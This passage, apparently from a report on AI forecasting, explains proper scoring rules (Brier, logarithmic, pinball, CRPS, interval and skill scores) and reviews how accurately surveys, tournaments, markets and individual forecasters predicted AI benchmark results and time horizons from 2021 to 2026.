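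| Probability given | Brier score | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 | 5.4 bits |
| 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 | 3.5 bits |

A bit is the surprise of one fair coin toss, so 5.4 bits is about as surprising as five or six heads in a row. The 1.9-bit gap reflects the ratio between the forecasts, since the second group thought the event 3.7 times as likely as the first did. The groups' Brier scores look more alike because both are close to 1, the worst possible score.

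The Brier score hardly distinguishes small probabilities from tiny ones. Someone who had given the milestone 0.1% would have scored 0.998, barely worse than 0.95, although the surprisal would have been 10 bits. Surprisal is more useful for questions about unlikely but important AI capabilities, where the difference between one in forty and one in a thousand could affect a policy. But a single forecast of 0% for something that happens has infinite surprisal, which makes any average that includes it infinite too. Bosse and colleagues say the logarithmic score is not robust, partly because it penalizes occasional bad forecasts so severely.

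Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which, like those behind LEAP's prizes, reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if any report other than the forecaster's true belief has a worse expected score. For example, suppose Leila believes that an event has a 30% chance and is scored by the Brier rule, where lower is better. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10%, it is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. In general, for a true belief q and a report p, the expected score changes with p at a rate of 2(p − q), so it is lowest when p equals q.

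The unsquared difference between forecast and outcome fails this test. Leila's expected penalty would be 0.42 if she reported 30% and 0.30 if she reported 0%, so she would do better to exaggerate. A survey that ranked people by this measure would reward those who rounded their forecasts to 0% or 100%, and an analyst might mistake the rounding for confidence.

When a score averages only a few events, one of them can change the result substantially. Epoch AI counts three of the survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings as answered yes, and the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Most of that score comes from the 30% forecast, which was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Without it, the average is 0.14, which is better than answering 50% every time.

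### Whole distributions

Surveys such as LEAP collect percentiles, and the pinball loss scores each of these separately. For a forecast q of the percentile τ (0.8 for the 80th), it is:

- τ × (outcome − q) if the outcome is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − outcome) if the outcome is below q

Unequal weights encourage forecasters to report the percentile they actually believe. For an 80th-percentile forecast, the penalty is 0.8 if the outcome is one hour above the forecast and 0.2 if it is one hour below. Raising the forecast lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher outcome exceeds 20%, so the expected penalty is lowest at the 80th percentile.

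If the outcome of Cotra's forecast were 100 hours, the losses would be 0.2 × 85 = 17 for the 20th percentile, 0.5 × 76 = 38 for the median and 0.8 × 60 = 48 for the 80th. The weighted interval score, which Bosse and colleagues use, is twice the average of these losses, or 69 hours. An outcome of 5.8 hours would differ from the median by about the same factor in the other direction but score only 16 hours. On a log scale the two outcomes score 1.22 and 1.24, which is fairer for a quantity that grows by doubling.

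The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the same idea to every percentile at once:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here y is the outcome, F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, and the term in braces is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be x or less?", and the CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

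For a normal forecast with standard deviation s, the integral equals s × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z is the error divided by s, Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z on a standard normal curve, and φ(z) is the height of that curve at z. For Cotra's log-scale forecast and an outcome of 100 hours, the score is 1.10. A forecast with the same median but half the spread would score 1.26, and one with twice the spread would score 0.89.

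Those differences are small given how confident the narrow forecaster was. That forecaster's curve is about 4,000 times lower than Cotra's at 100 hours, a difference of 12 bits in surprisal. The CRPS is suitable for measuring how close forecasters came, but too lenient for checking whether they had wrongly ruled out the result.

Changing the scale also affects the two measures differently. Bosse and colleagues point out that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of values. Converting hours to log-hours, for example, multiplies the height of every forecaster's probability curve at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when the scores are subtracted. The CRPS remains proper on either scale, but its ranking of forecasters can change. An analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results or publish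 the scores on both scales.

### Noise in the outcome

All these formulas treat the outcome as exact, but evaluation results also contain error. As Cotra noted, Anthropic could run only 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. The missing task adds little uncertainty, since the score would have been 80% or 82.5% if it had run, and the log-odds miss would have been 0.90 or 1.06. The number of tasks matters more if the aim is to judge the model's skill at such tasks in general. The standard error with 39 tasks is about 6 points, compared with 1.8 points for the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The 20-point miss is still more than three times the Cybench standard error.

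Time horizons are far noisier. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the calculation. The organisation gives each model about 230 tasks, whose lengths it knows from timing skilled people or from estimates. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The estimate of h for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

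On a log scale, that interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.64, which is larger than the 0.58 of Cotra's forecast. If a later model scored 100 hours with equally large measurement error, the combined standard deviation would be √(0.58² + 0.64²) = 0.87, and the outcome would lie only 1.6 standard deviations above the median instead of 2.4. The 2.4 figure is the right score for the forecast itself, because Cotra predicted the number that METR would report and the forecast's spread should already have included measurement error. The 1.6 figure is better for judging whether Cotra misjudged the ability of AI.

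When a result is as uncertain as Opus 4.6's, even the direction of a miss can be unclear. A forecast of 24 hours for that model would have had a log error of −0.7 against the central estimate, but the error ranges from −1.5 to +1.0 across the interval.

Most of this uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from losing the model's strong results on RE-Bench. METR suspects this shows how much a handful of tasks can matter, since Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Changes in method had smaller effects. Correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings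 are within a factor of three of a task's true length.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. But since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. About three-quarters of the probability in Cotra's forecast lay above 16 hours. Cotra had foreseen the problem and described the forecast's 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately.

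Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the wide intervals come largely from the choice of tasks, and that the differences between models are still generally significant. Tasks that happen to suit AI raise the horizons of both the old model and the new one. A forecast that the next model's horizon will be double the last one's on the same tasks can therefore be scored more precisely than a forecast of a 24-hour horizon.

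### Do 90% ranges contain 90% of outcomes?

About 30 forecasts can begin to show whether a person's stated confidence is justified, which a single forecast cannot do. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini built a survey of about that many questions for this purpose, *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). For half the questions, respondents give the probability of an event. For the other half, they give a range that they are 90% sure will contain the answer. They can ask to be reminded of their forecasts, and told how accurate they have been, every January from 2026 to 2030. Carlini was motivated by concern about overconfidence, and wrote that many people with firm opinions about AI would have been equally confident five years earlier, and completely wrong.

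The check is to count the ranges that contain the outcome. Someone with fifteen well-calibrated 90% ranges should expect 13 or 14 hits. Ten or fewer would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so it would be good evidence of overconfidence. That calculation assumes the outcomes are independent, which they seldom are in AI, because one unexpectedly strong model can break records on many tests at once.

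Experts have sometimes done well on this test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey that asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach various milestones. Only one of the 90% ranges that had come due had failed. The experts had been confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. But a range for a date can span decades, which makes it easy to get right.

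Gneiting and Raftery propose the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses so that people can't win with uselessly wide ranges. For a range meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width plus 2/α times how far the outcome fell outside it. Leila's 80% range from 38% to 50% was 12 points wide and the result was 12 points above it, so she scores 12 + 10 × 12 = 132. A colleague with a range from 20% to 70% scores 50. If the model had solved 45%, Leila would have scored 12 and the colleague still 50.

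### Better than what?

Forecasters deserve more credit for a small error on a quantity that changed a lot than for the same error on one that hardly moved. A skill score measures this by comparing the forecast with a simple reference forecast. When a perfect forecast would score zero, the formula is:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ reference forecast's error)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative number is worse. The most common reference is a forecast of no change. Cybench stood at 35% when the survey began, so a no-change forecast would have missed by 47 points. The median forecast missed by 20, for a skill of 1 − 20 ÷ 47 = 0.57. The skill on OSWorld is 0.74. The share for public concern about technology had been about 0.45% and ended at 0.625%, so a no-change forecast would have missed by less than 0.2 points. The median forecast missed by almost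 1.4, for a skill of about −7.

Any error in the starting value distorts the skill score. For SWE-bench Verified, the same forecasts and outcome give the respondents a skill score of 0.73 if the starting score was 55%, but 0.23 if it was the 71.7% that OpenAI announced during the survey.

No change is also an easy reference to beat when almost everything in the field has been rising. A stricter reference is a forecast that the past trend will continue. Cotra estimated that the trend since 2019 would bring the time horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but forecast a higher figure because growth might have sped up. If the outcome were 100 hours, Cotra's skill on a log scale would be 0.53 relative to a forecast of no change from January's 4.8 hours, but only about 0.11 relative to a trend forecast of 20 hours.

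However, extrapolating a trend can produce several different reference forecasts. According to Epoch AI, survey respondents who extrapolated past progress on RE-Bench reached different forecasts, apparently because they started from different data. An analyst who chooses the trend line after seeing the outcome can make almost any forecaster look skilful or foolish, so the trend line also needs to be recorded and dated before the outcome is known.

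Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose that the reference forecast for an event is 10% and Leila believes 20%. If the event does not happen, the reference's Brier score is 0.01, and dividing Leila's score by it multiplies hers by 100. If the event happens, the reference's score is 0.81, and dividing by it raises hers by only about 23%. Her best report for this one question is therefore about 0.3%, even though she believes 20%. The problem fades if the organiser averages the scores over many independent questions before dividing.

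Even a proper score compares forecasters fairly only if they answered the same questions. Someone who skipped Cybench in the 2025 survey avoided the largest benchmark miss, so they may look more skilful than someone who answered every question.

### Years early or late

Policymakers often want to know how much sooner or later than predicted something will happen. If the forecast was a date, the error in time is the actual date minus the predicted one. If the forecast was a level, an analyst can divide the miss by the usual rate of progress. For example, if the forecast was 24 hours and the outcome was 100 hours, the miss would be about two doublings. Cotra put the trend at slightly less than two doublings a year, so AI would be a little over a year ahead of the forecast.

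Errors measured in time are easy to understand and can be compared across very different quantities. But they become very large when progress is slow, as it often is for the last few points of a benchmark, and their full size can't be known until the predicted event happens. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The record at the end of the year was 80.9%, so the prediction was at least half a year early, and the full error was still unknown.

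The AI 2027 scenario describes AI's progress up to 2027, when AI systems take over coding and then improve themselves until they far surpass people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), gave each numerical prediction for 2025 a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In its simplest form, the multiplier is the actual change divided by the predicted change. The scenario had the SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, which gives a multiplier of about 0.19.

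In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure can be converted into dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing by 0.65 changes these to 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After adjusting for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

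The 65% depends heavily on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. They grouped them into categories and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This is reasonable, but at 84% the takeoff would start around May 2027 instead of the end of that year, before any adjustment for slower growth.

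The grade can also depend on which curve counts as the prediction. The 80% time horizon measured by METR was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally displayed, which contained an error.

Estimates of the starting point had a larger effect on one category, the speed-up that AI gives to AI software research, which was graded at only 17%. Kokotajlo explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the speed-up had grown about as much as the scenario predicted, but from a lower start, because the team had overestimated how useful AI already was in early 2025. The grade therefore did not mean that progress had been 17% as fast as expected. For example, suppose a scenario has the speed-up rising from 10% to 20%, and it really rises from 0% to 10%. Progress is exactly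 on pace when measured from the true starting value, but zero when measured from the scenario's. Lifland noted in the same discussion that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so both the starting and ending values are educated guesses.

The AI Futures Project regraded the scenario in August 2026 and estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Some of the increase was real. At the first grading, company valuations had been moving at 44% of the predicted pace. Lifland said in the Second Thoughts discussion that they had since caught up and that revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario.

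But the set of predictions had changed too. The team removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one on SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow. That would tend to raise the average. It also removed the computing-power predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace, and this would tend to lower an average over individual predictions. It left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company for lack of data, and split the research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. The low starting point still reduced the research speed-up score. The two grades alone therefore don't measure how much AI progress sped up between February and August. To measure that, the team would have to grade the same predictions on both dates, with the same starting values and averaging method.

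## How well have forecasters predicted benchmark scores?

Forecasters badly underestimated benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022 and came close for 2025. By late 2026, they had underestimated them again on most of the questions with available results. Each study had different forecasters, benchmarks and time spans, so the better result for 2025 does not mean people had learned to forecast AI. Accuracy also depended heavily on whether people made their forecasts just before or just after a new model raised the record.

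### The contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results, which were far above the forecasts on two of four benchmarks. Forecasters expected the record on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57.1%, and the score was 68%. In log-odds, the MATH miss was +1.94, almost twice the miss on Cybench in the 2025 survey. The misses on the other two benchmarks were smaller, with progress somewhat faster than predicted on video recognition and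 somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

The MATH and MMLU results both lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The misses were partly due to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, saw a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside Lifland's own 90% range, but thought the MATH result would very likely have stayed outside. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, whose software had no such limit. The group gave about a 75% chance that the MATH score in 2026 would be lower than the 50.3% actually reached in 2022.

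In 2021, Steinhardt found Hypermind's forecast of just over 50% on MATH by June 2025 surprisingly high, but AI reached that score three years early. A reader of the 2022 post pointed out that a similar jump had happened before, when the best score on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's introduction.

The size and direction of the MATH miss depended on timing, because Google happened to publish Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. The next year's question would still have exposed the error, but because the record rises in jumps, its value on a single date can mislead in either direction.

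Forecasts made soon after Minerva were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the MATH and MMLU scores for 30 June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared the predictions with the results. The MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast, and the MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had given very similar forecasts on the same date.

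Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median in July was 72.5%. Steinhardt publicly called that median too low at the time, arguing that combining two existing models' methods should already give 74.2%. On MATH, however, Hypermind's range was narrower than Steinhardt's and contained the result.

A participant in the Hypermind contest commented on the 2023 post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The rules for the MATH question excluded models that used a calculator, so the MATH record understated what AI could do with ordinary tools. In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code.

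### The 2022 tournament

The 169 superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They predicted benchmark scores for 2024, more than two years ahead, and for 2030. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports. Three of them concerned MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the scores AI achieved:

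| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These figures are best read as the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. A group whose median was exactly right would then have given about 50%. The experts were close to that on QuALITY and moderately low on the other two. The superforecasters were further off, and the MMLU result carried 3.8 bits of surprisal for them, against 2 bits for the experts. (Both groups gave much less to the gold-medal score that AI reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.)

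Unlike the Hypermind forecasters of 2021, neither group had ruled out what happened. If someone gave a result a one in four chance, seeing it happen is weak evidence against their beliefs. Three such results together are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three scores tend to rise as language models improve.

The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were far worse than their final ones. In the first stage, around July, they put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3% on June 30. Steinhardt suggests that they had not foreseen Minerva and may have run short of time. He adds that the experts may have heard of it before their forecasts were due. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably. One participant cited the Hypermind miss as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

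### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey had about a year to look ahead, and their median forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI also counted how often the outcome fell inside the 80% ranges that some respondents had given. The figures in brackets are the updated starting values that later respondents saw:

| Benchmark | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
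|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Two medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, so they show no consistent bias in either direction. The stated confidence was also about right, since about 81% of the 684 valid ranges across the five benchmarks contained the outcome, compared with the intended 80%.

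There are reasons to be cautious about that agreement. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The 684 ranges were tested against only five outcomes. The 85.8% for OSWorld may be based on the score before Epoch AI corrected it, in which case the true share is probably lower.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because the errors of two groups happened to cancel out. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Like Minerva, o3 greatly changed forecasts made only weeks apart, but this time the later group expected the next jump to come sooner than it did.

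The median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high. The many models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems at least once, so a single model would have had to beat their combined total to reach 88%. Predictions from people who followed AI closely were also too high, including the one in AI 2027 that Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded. Ajeya Cotra entered the survey in December 2024 and, as Planned Obsolescence reports, overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra still came third among the respondents.

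Forecasts for OSWorld are harder to judge because its developers kept changing it. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them depend on live web data. People who predicted 60% were forecasting scores on a somewhat different test from the one on which a model scored 72.6%, and nobody knows whether the new version was easier.

The respondents were an unusual group. They expected human-level machines soon, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI judged that hardly anyone in the world expected faster AI progress in the near term. If a group like this was roughly right, people with more ordinary expectations would probably have guessed too low, but the survey included too few of them to check.

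Survey respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected them sooner, with average scores of +0.059 and −0.014, a difference well within chance. This gives little support to the AI Futures Project's suggestion that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts meant AI was on course for the respondents' median date of 2030. A person can expect high benchmark scores and still believe that the tests miss much of what human workers do, so accurate benchmark forecasts cannot show which group has the better date.

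### LEAP's questions on coding and time horizons

The experts on the LEAP panel had a less extreme view of AI, and their benchmark forecasts were soon out of date. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competition programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute wrote that the question would now resolve at 33% or higher, so the median for 2026 is certain to be too low, and AI reached the median for 2030 about five years early.

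The miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set contained only 15 hard problems. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three. The experts' 14% corresponds to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no earlier model had solved. With 15 problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 points, so the gap between 14% and 33% may be partly due to chance in which problems were included. The rules also count the highest score by any model, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate a model's ability.

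Luck probably doesn't fully explain the low forecasts, because the scores kept rising. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the record at the end of 2025 as 53%. Todd, a writer and LEAP panelist, had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the average answer but still far too low. Some panelists did expect rapid progress, though the median doesn't show it. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

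In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP's organisers asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon because the model has to succeed more reliably. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year remaining.

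The panel predicted a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months, only slightly slower than the average pace since 2019. The forecasts were too low because the starting value was out of date within weeks and because progress had become faster than that average.

The experts' longer-term forecast is harder to reconcile with that pace. Their median date for a model first reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Combined with their shorter-term forecast, this implies 1.2 doublings in the rest of 2026, then about the same number over the next three or four years. This suggests that many panelists expected recent growth to continue for a few months and then slow sharply, although the two medians may come from different people, so no single expert need hold this view. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028, which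 is closer to a steady trend, and the public's was 2037.

Todd predicted 6 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 5 to 9 hours, and considered that forecast on track in October. By October, LEAP's mid-2025 forecasts for FrontierMath had proved much too low.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's overestimates for 2025 did not lead to very cautious forecasts for 2026. One of the 2026 forecasts used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks into one number. The highest score in January 2026 was 154, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra predicted 169, almost exactly what another year at that rate would produce. A score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, but Cotra expected about 80% because progress tends to slow near the top of a benchmark. By September the best FrontierMath score was 94%,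 according to Todd.

Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours, somewhat above the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published seven weeks later on 5 March, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

The reason was Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. That estimate was extremely uncertain, so Cotra also looked at results on METR's longest tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra reasoned that after ten more months of progress, AI was unlikely to still fail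 half of all 24-hour tasks.

The new guess assumed a much faster trend. Rising from 12 hours in February to 100 in December would take about three doublings, or one every three and a half months. As a further reason to expect rapid growth, Cotra argued that people can usually split a month-long project into nearly independent parts, so a model that can do each part may be able to do the whole. The horizon, which is measured by how long one person would need, could then rise very quickly without an equally large increase in the difficulty of the work. Cotra doubted that this would hold completely, because breaking a large project into clean pieces is itself difficult.

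On 20 November, METR published new measurements on longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week means about 40 hours at a 50% success rate, the result is near the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. On that reading, Cotra's revised growth rate was almost exactly right, but the revised level may prove too high, since 40 hours is closer on a log scale to the earlier estimate of 24 hours than to the revised 100. The comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind.

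Cotra had also made ten predictions about tasks with no numerical score. Five were tasks that AI had an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five were harder ones with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) judged them as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
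| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: disputed |

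If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, AI would succeed at about four tasks in the first column and one in the second by the end of the year. With four and a half months left, the count was consistent with that, although AI had completed several tasks earlier than Cotra expected. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

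Some of these verdicts are uncertain. Cotra left much of the checking to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable's first answer on the four-minute video was that it had been done, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. AI agents had proved new theorems, but critics doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write a paper alone. Cotra also noted that the ten tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work.

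### Forecasting platforms and markets

Public platforms can look very accurate because people can update their forecasts until a question closes. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) opened in December 2021 and closed on 1 January 2025. The final median of its 75 forecasters was 95.05%, and the answer was 94.8%. But a forecast made on the last day mostly reflects scores that are already public. The crowd's July 2022 forecasts, made almost a year before their deadline, are much better evidence that it could predict progress.

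Prices on the prediction market Manifold are also hard to compare with earlier forecasts. In June 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put the chance of a METR time horizon above 20 hours by the end of the year at 96%. Cotra's January forecast implies a little over 60%. The traders had five more months of news, including the Mythos result, so their greater confidence is not evidence that they forecast better. Manifold's price for a FrontierMath score of at least 80% was 99%, again long after most of the uncertainty had gone. To compare a market with a survey, an analyst would need the market price on the day the survey closed.

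### Forecasts that are still open

As of early December 2026, the year-end questions from LEAP, Cotra, Manifold and the second AI Digest survey have not formally resolved, even where the answer is already clear. The AI Digest survey closed on 25 January 2026 and covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look too pessimistic about AI progress. A forecast of the top score is shown to be too low as soon as a model beats it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline arrives. Todd's October tally, which found that almost everyone had underestimated AI, includes several year-end forecasts, and any that were too high could not yet be counted as misses. The AI Digest survey for 2025 avoids this problem because all five benchmark questions had reached their deadline, and its forecasts erred in both directions.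 Early scoring does not explain the miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, however, because that forecast had to allow for four more years of progress and was exceeded almost at once.

The time-horizon questions may also be hard to resolve. METR has warned that its older tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and results from its newer tasks are not directly comparable with the starting values that forecasters saw. Cotra accepted in January that new tasks would change the measurement somewhat. For other forecasts, the organisers will have to decide whether a score on the new tasks counts.

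The 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2030 are not yet due, but the MATH question is no longer much of a test of forecasting. The record had already reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, so even a perfect score in 2030 would add only about 5 points.

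## Why did so few people foresee AI's progress in mathematics?

Some of the largest recorded misses in forecasting AI have been about mathematics. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, AI won gold at the hardest contest for school students, solved nearly all of a benchmark of research-level problems, and then proved theorems nobody had been able to prove. Most forecasts were too low at each stage, but by very different amounts, and those differences help show which assumptions failed.

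### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which secondary-school students write full proofs for six problems over two days. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' median forecast for an AI gold medal was about 2035, and the experts' was about 2030. This result surprised the superforecasters more than any of the three benchmark scores in the same tournament.

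Two well-known writers on AI risk had estimated the chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected more sudden jumps. They argued about the Olympiad in November 2021, and Christiano set down the terms of a bet three months later in a LessWrong post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance of this below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in one of those contests.

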